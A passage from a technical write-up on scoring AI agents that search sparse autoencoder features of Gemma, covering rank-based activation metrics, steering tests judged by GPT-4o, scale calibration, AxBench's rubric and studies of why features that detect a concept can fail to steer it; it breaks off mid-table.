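| Silent texts out of eight | Mean rank (score) | Median rank (score) | Geometric mean rank (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 (144) | 5 (144) | 5 (144) |
| 1 | 16,388 (0.16) | 5 (144) | 18 (84) |
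| 2 | 32,772 (0.08) | 5 (144) | 64 (34) |
| 3 | 49,155 (0.05) | 5 (144) | 227 (11) |

The median is too lenient, since a feature could fail to activate on three of the eight texts without penalty. With the geometric mean, each such text lowers the score substantially, but the other seven still count.

Researchers who work on knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts, have argued about the same choice, because they test a system by how highly it ranks the correct missing fact. *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction* (2020) points out that the mean rank reflects every change in performance. The share of cases in the top $k$, a common alternative, doesn't distinguish a rank just outside the top $k$ from one far below it. *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* (2022) finds that the arithmetic mean leans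 towards large rank values and the mean reciprocal rank towards small ones, and favours the geometric mean as the best compromise.

The geometric mean looks like the better choice for feature discovery too. The Activation score already penalises a feature for missing a text, so a prominence score that falls to nearly zero for the same reason adds little information about how strong the feature is when it fires.

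Kimi K3's average Rank score is 74.30 and GPT-5.6 Sol's is 51.65. Some of this gap is probably also due to texts that Sol's features miss entirely, rather than to weak responses. Across all tasks, Kimi K3's features respond to 99.17% of the positive texts and Sol's to 94.17%. With eight positive texts per task, Kimi K3's features miss about one text every fifteen tasks, and Sol's miss about one every two tasks.

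The same problem can affect the reference feature, but there it raises the submission's score instead of lowering it. In Claude Opus 5's probes for tax filing, the reference ranked 172nd on a text about the filing threshold, 3rd on one about itemized deductions and 17,690th on one about Form 4868. A rival, feature 64827, ranked 1st, 2nd and 2nd. If these three had been the test texts, the one about Form 4868 would have raised the reference's mean rank from 88 to 5,955. The rival would have gained little, scoring 199.9 instead of 196.6, because it was already far ahead of the reference on the filing threshold text. A weaker submission with a mean rank of 600 would have gained far more, scoring 182 instead of 25.

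### Whether activation sizes are comparable

Sorting features by activation assumes that an activation of 10 means the same for all of them. This is partly justified in the Gemma Scope dictionaries, where a feature's activation is the length of the vector it adds to the rebuilt state. On Portuguese text, the reference adds a vector about 3.5 times as long as feature 49607 does.

Features also differ in how strongly they usually activate. For this reason, *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses sparse autoencoder features to find where one language model outperforms another, sets a separate cutoff for each feature, based partly on that feature's highest activation. Relative to their own highest activations, the two Portuguese features swap order. On the test sentences, 49607 averages 53% of its highest activation in the benchmark's published tables (10.0), and the reference averages 41% of its own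 (45.58, on the French passage about Brazil). The true maxima may be higher, but 49607 is at least not weak relative to its recorded maximum.

A feature's activation also depends on the length of the internal state it is computed from. Ignoring thresholds and constants, the activation equals the length of the encoder vector times the length of the state times the cosine of the angle between them. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, argue that this product is the wrong quantity to measure, because a model's layers rescale the state to a standard length before they use it. When they swapped the directions of two tokens' states, the model's output changed 219 times as much as when they swapped the lengths.

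They then trained dictionaries on Qwen3-8B whose encoder relies mostly on the cosine. The best single feature in these dictionaries identified labelled concepts with 81.3% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for a standard dictionary. Of the standard dictionary's 64,450 live features, 55,789 had no counterpart in the new one, and 86% of those features' activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest states. Such features can activate very strongly without responding to any particular concept.

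On a single token, a longer state raises all feature activations roughly in proportion, so their order hardly changes. But the benchmark ranks features over whole texts, and different features may peak on different tokens. With encoder vectors of length 1, a feature with a cosine of 0.2 on a state of length 100 gets an activation of 20, while one with a cosine of 0.1 on a state of length 300 gets 30 and ranks higher. It is unclear how much this affects the benchmark. Naihin and Stambler didn't test JumpReLU autoencoders, the kind in Gemma Scope, and their gain on Gemma-2-2B was only 3.4 percentage points.

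Ranks also depend on the dictionary. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, the feature that ranks 5th on seven texts and misses the eighth would have a mean rank of 2,052 instead of 16,388, and would score 1.3 instead of 0.16 against the same reference. Feature splitting also affects rank, because features that share a concept may each carry less of the activation and compete with one another for the top ranks.

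### Features that fire strongly on everything

Rank doesn't depend on the controls, so a feature that is always among the strongest gets a high score for every concept. One that ranked second on all eight Portuguese sentences would score 173, even if it also ranked second on every English one.

Feature 19127 may be close to this. Claude Opus 5 rejected it for the cat task as a detector of the letters c-a-t, but that description was probably too narrow. While looking for Portuguese, Kimi K3 measured the same feature at 35.33 on an English passage about a trip to the market and 39.75 on the Spanish translation, and neither passage contains those letters in sequence.

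Features that are active on a large share of tokens can be meaningful. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) sorts them into types, including some that track a token's position relative to a sentence or paragraph boundary and some that respond to whether a word carries meaning. But they are poor results for someone looking for a feature about a specific topic, such as Portuguese or tax filing. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for writing text that activates a chosen feature, discards features with an activation density above 2% to avoid ones that are always on.

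*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) combines strength with selectivity to score features in robot models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. It multiplies Cohen's d, for the difference in a feature's activation between tasks with and without a concept, by the share of samples in which the feature is among the 64 most active. An always-on feature has a high share but a d near zero, so its score is low. A feature whose high average activation comes from a few samples has a low share, which reduces its score. Feature 49607 would score poorly under this rule, because its best rank in Sol's final ten probes was 188. However, the cutoff of 64 suits dictionaries that allow only 64 active features at a time.

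Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, compared strength with timing as a guide to which features matter. They ranked features by average activation over a whole task, by average activation around key moments such as the gripper closing, and by how sharply activation changed at those moments. In OpenVLA, a robot model, the features whose activation changed at key moments had the strongest effects on behaviour. The result was less clear in a second model, where one component barely responded to edits of single features and another failed under nearly every ranking.

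### The case for measuring strength

If more than 600 features are more active than feature 49607 on a typical Portuguese sentence, 49607 is probably a minor part of how the model represents that sentence. Tan and colleagues argue for scoring rank and selectivity together because a feature can be selective but too weak to be the main representation of a concept. A poor rank doesn't prove that another feature represents Portuguese better, since many of the stronger features may concern the topic or the grammar instead of the language. Here, though, the reference feature is a much stronger candidate and also separates the test texts perfectly.

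Activation strength determines how much ablating a feature changes the model's internal state. Jin and colleagues edit a feature by multiplying its activation $z_f$ by a factor $\alpha$, which changes the internal state by $(\alpha - 1)\,z_f\,d_f$. Setting $\alpha$ to zero removes the feature, and the size of the change equals its activation. Removing 49607 from a Portuguese sentence would therefore subtract a vector of length about 5 at its most active tokens, compared with 18 or 19 for the reference. Steering adds a fixed amount however active the feature normally is, which helps explain how 49607 can steer the model slightly better than the reference despite its rank.

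*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measures a feature's strength on an input by its dominance, which is its activation divided by the sum of all features' activations. Rank doesn't capture this share, since the top-ranked feature might account for 40% of the total activation on one input and 2% on another. Across the dictionaries Zhang and Wang evaluated, the ten most frequently active features supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some dictionaries more than 30%. They argue that researchers should give such features more weight when judging a dictionary, because misreading a dominant feature distorts a large part of the explanation.

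They also found that the most dominant features were systematically less interpretable than the others and more likely to duplicate one another. Strong features therefore warrant closer checking, and a high rank does not replace testing what the feature responds to.

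## Causal steering: what happens when the feature is added to the model

Selectivity and rank describe when a feature is active, but not how it affects the text the model writes. To measure that effect, Tan and colleagues steer Gemma with the feature, and another language model rates how much of the concept appears in Gemma's answers. The Steering score runs from 0 to 100. All ten agents score lower on it than on the benchmark's other two measures. The best agent, Grok 4.6, averages 31.47, compared with 57.75 for the reference features.

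### The procedure

Each feature goes through 20 instructions. In the Portuguese task, for example, Gemma has to introduce itself in two sentences, multiply 17 by 24 and write a four-line poem about moonlight. None of the instructions asks for Portuguese. Gemma answers each one three times:

- with no change to its internal state
- with $\alpha$ times the feature's decoder direction added at every token, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha\, d_f$
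- with a random direction of the same length added instead, using the same $\alpha$.

Gemma always outputs its most probable next token, so differences between the three answers come from the intervention, not chance. Answers stop after 64 tokens in most tasks, 128 in four of the language tasks and 192 in the cat task.

The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads the instruction and the three answers in shuffled order, without knowing which is which. It rates the target relevance of each answer from 0 to 4:

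| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No sign of the concept |
| 1 | Weak or ambiguous signs |
| 2 | Implicit but recognisable |
| 3 | Explicit, or several specific signs |
| 4 | The concept dominates the answer |

Each concept also has its own criteria. For Portuguese, most of the answer has to be connected, grammatical Portuguese, and Portuguese names, borrowed words or similar-looking Spanish don't count. The judge separately rates how well the answer carries out the instruction, from 0 to 4, and marks an answer as broken if it is incoherent, severely repetitive or cut off too early to be useful. It does all this twice, with the answers in a different order each time.

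Only target relevance enters the score:

$$\text{Steering} = 25 \times \max(0,\ T_f - T_{\text{control}})$$

$T_f$ is the average target relevance of the answers with the feature added, and the factor of 25 converts the 0-to-4 ratings to a 0-to-100 scale. $T_{\text{control}}$ is the higher of two averages, one for the unchanged answers and one for the answers with the random direction added. A feature therefore gets no credit for content that Gemma would have written anyway or that a random direction of the same size would also have produced.

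### Two Portuguese features that steer about equally well

GPT-5.6 Sol's faint feature, 49607, slightly outscores the much stronger reference, 41424. These are their target relevance ratings on some of the 20 instructions, averaged over the judge's two passes:

| Instruction | 49607 | 41424 (reference) |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce yourself | 4 | 4 |
| Poem about moonlight | 4 | 4 |
| 17 times 24 | 4 | 2 |
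| Compare solar and wind energy | 4 | 2.5 |
| Explain an HTTP request | 2.5 | 4 |
| Explain gravity to a child | 3 | 4 |
| Debugging tips for Python | 1.5 | 2 |

Feature 49607's ratings on the 20 instructions total 71, an average of 3.55. Both controls average zero, so its score is 25 × 3.55, or 88.75. The reference averages 3.40 and scores 85.00. One rating point on one instruction changes the score by 1.25 points, so the 3.75-point gap comes from a difference of three rating points. Feature 49607 is rated higher than the reference on seven instructions, lower on five and the same on eight, which is little reason to think that it steers better.

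Claude Opus 4.8's feature, 27283, scores 84.38. The other three features that agents submitted in that run score 0 because Gemma still answered every instruction in English. Those three also had the lowest Activation scores of the six, but 49607's weak activation did not lower its steering score.

The target relevance ratings don't depend only on the amount of Portuguese. The HTTP answer with feature 49607 is entirely in Portuguese, but its target relevance is only 2.5. The reference's answer to the multiplication, which is also in Portuguese but repeats its explanation, is rated 2. On 19 of the 20 instructions, the judge gave 49607 the same average for target relevance as for following the instruction. The judge seems to have lowered the target relevance of poor answers, so some of the difference between these features may reflect answer quality.

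### What the random direction rules out

Across the 13 tasks in which every agent submitted something other than the reference at least once, every control answer had a target relevance of zero, so subtracting the controls changed nothing. This shows that the concepts don't appear by themselves or as a side effect of disturbing the model. But a random direction is an easy control to beat, because the internal state has thousands of dimensions and a random direction is very unlikely to point towards Portuguese or tax forms.

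*SteerCheck* (2026) says such directions preserve only scale, and it also compares steering vectors with two stricter kinds of control. The first is a random vector confined to the eight main directions in which the model's internal states vary. The second is calculated from the same data and in the same way as the real vector, but with the sign of each example flipped at random.

Stricter controls don't always change the conclusion. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), vectors computed from pairs of contrasting examples shifted behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average, compared with 0.001 for random vectors of the same length. Vectors computed from shuffled labels also had almost no effect, nor did vectors chosen to disrupt the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real ones. The effect therefore depended on the vector's direction, although the paper notes that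 this doesn't make that direction the model's only representation of the behaviour.

Steering with a random direction can also affect the output. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the rate of outputs in the study's "social" category by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. If the feature had been compared only with no steering, this general disturbance would have been counted as part of the feature's effect. The paper also cautions that results from one random direction are little guide to what others would do. Tan and colleagues generate their random direction from a fixed seed, so it is probably the same in every test.

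Other features would make a better control, because the dictionary learned their directions from Gemma's internal states. The three Portuguese submissions that scored 0 already partly serve as this control. Adding just any learned direction evidently isn't enough to make Gemma switch languages.

### Choosing the steering scale

The same feature can have no effect at a low $\alpha$ and wreck the output at a high one, so the score depends on how the evaluator sets $\alpha$. Each reference feature has a fixed scale, which is 45, 60, 120, 160 or 240 depending on the task. For other submissions, the evaluator searches around that value:

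1. It multiplies the reference's scale by 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5. For Portuguese, where the reference has a scale of 160, this gives 80, 120, 160, 200 and 240.
2. At each scale, Gemma answers five calibration prompts that are not among the final 20.
3. An automatic check discards any scale at which fewer than 90% of the answers are intact. With five prompts, all five have to pass.
4. Of the remaining scales, the evaluator takes the one at which most answers contain keywords for the concept. It breaks ties first by the average keyword score and then in favour of the smaller scale.

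If no scale passes the check, the evaluator tries four lower scales, which range from 10 to 60 in the Portuguese task. It doesn't do this for the reference, so the reference and a submission are compared under slightly different conditions.

If a feature never brings out a keyword, all the scales that survive the check are tied, and the last tie-break selects the smallest. This is probably what happened to feature 68458, which Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna submitted for Portuguese. The evaluator tested it at 80, and tested features 49607 and 27283 and the reference at 160. A larger scale probably wouldn't have made 68458 work, since Gemma's English was already degraded at 80, where the four-line poem ran to twelve lines and contained the same verses three times.

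A single grid of scales can still underrate some features. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measured the smallest scale at which each of 100 features produced an effect of a fixed size. In one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, 88 features reached that effect, at scales that differed by up to a factor of five. At layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, only 54 did. In the raw outputs, the other features did change the model's behaviour when the researchers steered far enough in the negative direction. A feature may therefore score low only because the grid did not extend far enough.

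### A push far beyond normal activations

The steering scales of 80 to 240 are much larger than the activations in the Portuguese test. The two can be compared directly because the decoder directions have length 1, which puts both in the same units. Lieberum and colleagues divide the internal states by a constant during training, but they undo this afterwards by rescaling the thresholds and bias terms, which leaves the decoder directions unchanged. Steering at 160 therefore adds a vector of length 160 to the state.

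| | 49607 | 41424 (reference) |
|---|---|---|
| Activations on the Portuguese test sentences | 2.6 to 10.0 | 14.4 to 25.4 |
| Average | 5.3 | 18.5 |
| Steering scale | 160 | 160 |
| Steering scale divided by average activation | 30 | 8.6 |

The lowest scale on the main grid, 80, is eight times the highest of these activations for feature 49607 and three times the highest for the reference. The real difference is larger because steering adds the vector at every token, including tokens where the feature would normally be inactive.

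A push of this size also weakens everything else in the state, because Gemma rescales the state to a standard length before each part of a layer uses it. Suppose a state has length 160 and is perpendicular to the feature's direction. Adding a vector of length 160 in that direction makes the state about 226 long, so after rescaling, the original content is only 71% as large as it would be without the push. With a vector of length 5.3, it would be more than 99.9% as large. The true lengths vary by layer and token, but the example shows why a strong push can make Gemma stop following the instruction.

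The later layers may also have had no training on states like these. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests this as one reason why strong steering produces incoherent text, while weak steering fails to change what the model would otherwise have written. *Why Steering Works* (2026) turns the idea into a simple model in which later layers process a state less reliably the further steering moves it from naturally occurring states. In experiments in *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), the intended effect levelled off as $\alpha$ increased, while repetition became sharply worse.

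The result for feature 49607 is narrower than a score of 88.75 might suggest. Its direction steers Gemma towards Portuguese at a scale of 160, about 30 times the feature's usual activation. This doesn't show whether an activation of 5 would also nudge Gemma towards Portuguese, and the effect at 160 can't simply be divided by 30, because later layers don't respond in proportion. Steering both features at the same scale also removes the natural difference in their strength. That is reasonable for comparing directions, but it means that steering can't make up for a poor rank as evidence that a feature matters to the model.

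Some researchers keep steering closer to the normal range. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) tested scales from 1 to 100 and chose 10 as a compromise between producing visible changes and keeping states that still looked normal. *A Coin Flip Per Token* limits how far the steered state can extend along the direction, using the feature's natural range as a guide. A score from such a test would be better evidence of the feature's ordinary role, although fewer features would probably pass.

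### High relevance and broken text in the real-estate task

An answer can get full marks for target relevance and still be useless because it doesn't follow the instruction. When Gemma is steered with GLM-5.2's feature for clinical symptoms at a scale of 180 and asked for a two-sentence self-introduction, it introduces itself as a 32-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes. It then switches to the third person, reports breathlessness on exertion and breaks off in the middle of a list.

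The task on real estate listings provides measurements of this problem. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 rejected feature 84434 in favour of 17219, as described in the section on selectivity, while Kimi K3 submitted 84434.

| Feature | AUROC | Steering effect (0 to 1) | Following the instruction (0 to 4) | Broken outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27182 (reference) | 1.000 | 0.394 | 0.5 | not given |
| 17219 | 0.917 | 0.900 | 1.1 | 32.5% |
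| 84434 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.1 | 52.5% |

The steering effect is the Steering score divided by 100. By that measure, 84434 is the best of the three, though more than half of its outputs are broken. If broken outputs counted as zero, 17219 would rank above 84434, the other submission. The judge rates 40 outputs per feature, from 20 instructions and two passes. It marked 21 of 84434's outputs as broken, so even if the other 19 were all rated 4, the score would be 47.5. It marked 13 of 17219's outputs as broken. The ratings for 17219 add up to at least 144 out of 160, and counting those 13 as zero would remove at most 52 points, leaving a score of at least 57.5.

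The calibration should have prevented this, since a scale is kept only if all five of its calibration answers are intact. If half of a feature's answers broke at some scale, all five would be intact only about 3% of the time. The automatic check probably passes some answers that the judge would call broken. The problem also occurs outside real estate. In the 13 tasks where every agent submitted an alternative to the reference, 21% to 32% of the outputs from those alternatives were broken, depending on the agent.

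Poor instruction-following is partly a result of what the test asks for. When the feature is for a language, the model can still do the task in that language. With feature 49607, Gemma writes four lines about moonlight in Portuguese, so full marks on both ratings are possible. But an answer can hardly be a property listing from start to finish and also explain gravity to a child. For topics and document types, an answer with high target relevance will often follow the instruction less well. The two ratings don't always move in opposite directions, though. The reference feature for real estate did worse than both submissions on both ratings.

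### AxBench's rubric

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, include quality in the score itself. Their benchmark compares ways of controlling a model, and on it a written prompt worked better than steering with sparse autoencoder features. A judge rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept ($C$), how closely it relates to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The score is the harmonic mean:

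$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

If any of the ratings is 0, so is the score. A few combinations show how different this is from an ordinary average:

| Answer | $C$ | $I$ | $F$ | Average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer with the concept worked in | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| Good answer with a touch of the concept | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Concept dominates, clumsy and barely on topic | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
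| Fluent property listing, unrelated to the instruction | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.0 |
| Normal answer without the concept | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.0 |

The ratings in the second row are for a real answer in the paper, in which the model explained natural selection when prompted to express positive feelings. The Steering score uses only target relevance, so the first, third and fourth answers would tie for best.

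Wu and colleagues use a separate prompt for each rating because, with a single combined prompt, the judge usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the answer followed the instruction. They added a fluency rating because scattered words related to both the concept and the instruction could otherwise get a high score. Their instruction rating is more lenient than the one in SAEScientist-Bench, since it measures only whether the answer is on the instruction's topic, not whether it does what the instruction asks.

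Wu and colleagues also choose the scale differently. They set $\alpha$ to a factor times the feature's highest recorded activation, as do Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, so a feature with a lower maximum activation gets a smaller scale. The highest recorded activation is 10.0 for feature 49607 and 45.58 for the Portuguese reference, so a factor of 4 would give scales of about 40 and 182. The Portuguese test used a scale of 160 for both features, which corresponds to a factor of 16 for 49607 and 3.5 for the reference.

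For each concept, Wu and colleagues try 14 factors, pick the one with the best overall score on five instructions and report its score on another five. Larger factors lowered the instruction rating for every method. In the earlier layers they tested, the concept rating also rose at first and then fell. A harmonic mean therefore favours a moderate factor. But in SAEScientist-Bench, only the check for broken output and the tie-break towards smaller scales limit $\alpha$.

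AxBench's rubric is better for controlling a model. Rating the concept separately has some merit for identifying what a direction represents, because a harmonic mean of zero can mean either that the feature has no effect or that it produces the right concept in a broken output. But the share of broken outputs then has to appear next to the concept score, because otherwise feature 84434 looks like the best real-estate feature.

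### Adding, removing and using a feature

Steering tests whether adding a feature can produce the concept, but testing whether the concept disappears without the feature requires ablation. For Portuguese, one could give Gemma a question in Portuguese, remove feature 49607 at every token and see whether the reply is still in Portuguese. The benchmark's English instructions wouldn't work for this test because the feature is inactive on them, which leaves nothing to remove.

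*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats ablation as evidence that a feature is necessary on the inputs tested, and steering as evidence that its direction is sufficient in a particular context. Steering may bypass the computation that normally activates the feature. A feature can easily pass one test and fail the other. For example, if several features carry the information that a text is in Portuguese, adding any of them might switch the model's output to Portuguese, while removing just one might change nothing.

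Redundancy in the model makes a negative result from ablation hard to interpret. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies the features behind a model's assistant persona, reports a preliminary check in which ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour associated with it. This is partly because the model has the same information at several tokens and can recover it from one when it is missing at another. The study therefore relies on steering along and against each feature's direction, though it acknowledges that this takes the model outside its normal range. Steering against a direction differs from ablation because it can push the state past zero, to a value the feature never has.

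Neither test shows whether the model uses the feature in ordinary operation. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) addresses this by using only values that the feature takes on natural inputs. The researchers take a pair of inputs on which the model behaves differently, set the feature on one input to its value on the other, and measure how much of the difference in behaviour this transfers. They applied this method to published features for whether a model recognises the person or thing in a question. Steering with these features changed how often the model declined to answer, but swapping their natural values transferred only a small fraction of the difference in behaviour between familiar and unfamiliar names.

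The same could be true of feature 49607. One could test this by swapping the feature's activations between a Portuguese request and its English translation. The English version would then have an activation of around 5 instead of 160. If Gemma still replied in English, the feature could still be a good way to make Gemma write Portuguese, but it would explain little of how Gemma normally chooses its language.

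## Why a feature can detect a concept and fail to steer it

The reference feature for real estate listings separates the test texts perfectly, yet it steers far less strongly than feature 17219, which separates them less well. Several mechanisms can cause this kind of mismatch, and more than one may affect the same feature. But a low Steering score doesn't always reflect a mismatch. The three Portuguese features that failed to steer also detected Portuguese poorly, so the agents had probably picked the wrong features.

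A feature can detect a concept and fail to steer it because ordinary text shows only part of how a model can respond. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that activations and outputs on natural text don't, in general, determine the effect of an intervention. Two models can give the same outputs on every natural input and still react differently when someone moves the internal state in a direction along which it never varies on natural inputs. In one of their examples, the state consists of two numbers that are always equal on natural text, and the later layers use only the second. A feature that reads and writes the first number predicts the output perfectly, but adding to that number doesn't change the output.

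Guo and colleagues also measured the gap in four language models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a line relating each feature's activation to the model's confidence in the answer, and used its slope to predict the effect of editing the feature. They compared this with a prediction from the gradient, which is the model's actual sensitivity to a tiny change in the state. For features that a statistical test had linked to the answer, the gradient effect was typically only 3% to 5% of what the slope implied. When they removed single features, the gradient gave the correct direction of change in 91% to 97% of cases, and the slope in 17% to 35%. (They counted a prediction of no change as wrong, which is how the slope could do worse than a coin flip.)

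The gradient is reliable only for modest steering. For most features, it was off by more than half at five times the feature's highest activation. The benchmark steers feature 49607 at 16 times its highest recorded activation, so a gradient would probably predict its Steering score poorly.

### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues attribute many steering failures to the different roles features play. An input feature mainly represents something about the text the model is reading, while an output feature mainly influences what the model writes next. To tell them apart, the team uses the logit lens, which scores every token in the vocabulary by multiplying a vector by the model's output matrix as if no layers remained. The 20 tokens that score highest for a feature's decoder direction form a list, $L$, of tokens the direction seems to promote.

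The input score compares this list with the tokens that activate the feature. The team takes 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate it and picks the token with the highest activation in each. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, then

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T \cap L|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," while the team amplifies the feature by ten times the activation of the strongest feature present. They find the token in $L$ that the model now ranks highest as its next token, and combine its rank $r$ with its probability $p$:

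$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

Here $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, about 256,000 tokens for Gemma 2. The rank makes little difference, since even a token at rank 1,000 keeps 99.6% of its probability. In practice, the output score is close to the increase in the probability of one token.

Two features show how far apart the scores can be:

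| | "Primary" feature | "Hair" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 8 | 22 |
| Top tokens on the list | forms of "primary" | forms of "hair" |
| Input score | 0.82 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.81 |
| Moderate steering | a sentence about a teacher | a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair |
| Strong steering | "school" over and over | "hair" over and over |

The "primary" feature seems to represent that the current word is "primary", so steering with it makes the model continue with "school", the word that often comes next. Similarly, a feature with "contact" at the top of its list makes the model write "lenses". Arad and colleagues found that features with an input score of at least 0.1 tended to produce words that commonly occur alongside their top token, so a feature can detect a word well but steer the model towards the word's usual neighbours.

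Features that detect a concept (input features) tend to occur in earlier layers than features that steer it (output features). The team scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores are high and output scores are close to zero. In the last third the pattern reverses, and in between both scores are low. Few features score high on both. SAEScientist-Bench uses layers 9 and 20 of 42, where output features are rare, which may be one reason the agents do worst on steering. But three of the Portuguese features have Steering scores above 84 at layer 9, so an early layer doesn't rule out strong steering.

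On AxBench, which scores steering from 0 to 2, dropping features with an output score below 0.1 raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. A written prompt still scored higher, at about 1.07. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but they are comparing against the lower scores in the original AxBench study (0.191 and 0.140). In their own experiment, the filter raised the average by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filtered average also excludes every concept whose feature failed the filter, so it shows that the output score picks out features that steer well, but not that every concept has such a feature.

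Both scores depend on the logit lens, which ignores what later layers do with the direction and is often hard to interpret in early layers. They also work best for concepts that a few tokens can represent. No list of 20 tokens adequately represents Portuguese or a tax return, so a feature could steer towards either and still have a low output score. The input score also does not measure selectivity, and a feature that fires on "her" just before "hair" would have an input score of 0 even if it detected passages about hair perfectly.

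Some features that seem to detect a concept but fail to steer it may have the wrong label. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose features for Gemma-2-9B by comparing their activations with the tags that users had given to Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They discarded features with an output score below 0.001 and tuned the steering scale for each remaining feature. On AxBench, these features came close to the reference result for LoRA, a fine-tuning method, though prompting remained better. When they used only the activation-based parts of their selection, the features were still "surprisingly causal" of their labels. Good evidence from activations can therefore help identify features that steer, though it doesn't guarantee that they will.

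### Signals that later layers ignore

A model can represent something clearly and still make little use of it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma-2-2B with questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. The model made up an answer about 70% of the time. Yet from layer 5 onwards, a linear classifier applied to the model's internal state separated 50 such questions from 50 about real things with an AUROC of 1.000.

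One sparse autoencoder feature at layer 22 fired for 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones. With half credit for ties, that is an AUROC of 0.94, or 88 on the benchmark's Activation scale. Amplifying the feature by a factor of up to 50 did not make the model refuse more often.

They also steered with two directions that were not single features. The first was the difference between the model's average states for invented and real names. It separated the two groups perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less. The second came from the model's output matrix, which has a vector for every token. It was the average vector for cautious first words such as "Unfortunately" minus the average for confident ones such as "The". Adding it reduced made-up answers from about 70% to about 40% without making the model refuse any real questions. So detection and control are not completely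 separate even here.

Galeone and colleagues attribute the weak control to a copying mechanism. At layer 25, the logit lens gives "Nor", the first piece of "Norlandia", a probability of about 99%. The part of the state outside the detection direction is typically 12 times as large as the part along it, and removing the smaller part barely changes the prediction of "Nor". The detection direction also slightly favours "The", a common start to a made-up answer, over words such as "fictional". This explains why the signal has so little influence, but not why invented names in particular go wrong, since the imbalance is even greater for real names, and the model usually answers questions about those correctly.

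The team measures the gap with the cosine between the detection direction from the output matrix and a refusal direction, built the same way from words such as "No" and "cannot". If detecting an invented name and refusing to answer used the same direction, the cosine would be 1. It was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models, while two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's state would typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

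This small positive value may come largely from the word lists. Both directions add the vector for "I" and subtract the vector for "The", but the detection direction adds "It" and the refusal direction subtracts it. If the vectors for different words were perpendicular and equally long, these shared words alone would give a cosine of $0.05/\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.5}$, or 0.11. Real word vectors aren't perpendicular, but the shared words could help explain why such different models have similar cosines.

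Galeone and colleagues found that the cosine doesn't predict whether steering will work. They also studied Gemma's habit of wrapping JSON, a data format, in code fences. A single direction from the output matrix both detects this habit and removes it completely, yet it is nearly perpendicular to a detection direction calculated from activations, as with invented names. A more useful difference between the two cases is whether the direction that controls the behaviour also detects it. The code-fence direction does so almost perfectly, while the refusal direction detects invented names with an AUROC of only about 0.7.

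As a partial fix, the team rotated the detection direction by 15° towards refusal. On a new set of questions, steering with the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% without steering to 73% for obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, with one wrong refusal among 55 real questions. These increases don't show how much the rotation contributed, because the baseline had no steering at all. On the 20 invented names that the team used to choose the angle, the model refused 85% of the time with the original direction and 90% with the rotated one.

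Steering can also fail because the behaviour doesn't depend on the concept. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) studied whether Gemma 3 4B distinguishes a paper loss, on an investment the person still holds, from a realised loss, on one they have already settled. This difference affects how much risk people take next. A direction at layer 18 separated the two kinds of prompt, including new ones. Adding multiples of it from −50 to 150 left the median wager and the median risk rating unchanged. The mean wager rose slightly with both positive and negative multiples, which suggests a general disturbance.

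The direction did have a small effect when the model had to identify which kind of outcome the prompt described. Adding it at a scale of 100 raised the share of "realised" answers from 14% to 20%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 12%. The model may therefore represent the distinction without using it to choose a wager. However, Walsh and Barkett added the direction only at the last token, and they left out about a quarter of the steered answers because they couldn't match valid numbers. Their test is also harder in one respect than SAEScientist-Bench's, because the direction has to change another decision, whereas SAEScientist-Bench only checks whether a feature brings its own concept into the text.

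### Reading and steering at different layers

Researchers often steer at the layer where a linear classifier, or probe, recognises the concept best. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested this habit in three models that accept text, audio and images. At each layer, they measured how well probes recognised emotions and how much steering changed the emotion of the model's writing, according to a separate classifier. The best layers for the two were at least seven apart in every model:

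| Model | Number of layers | Best for probing | Best for steering |
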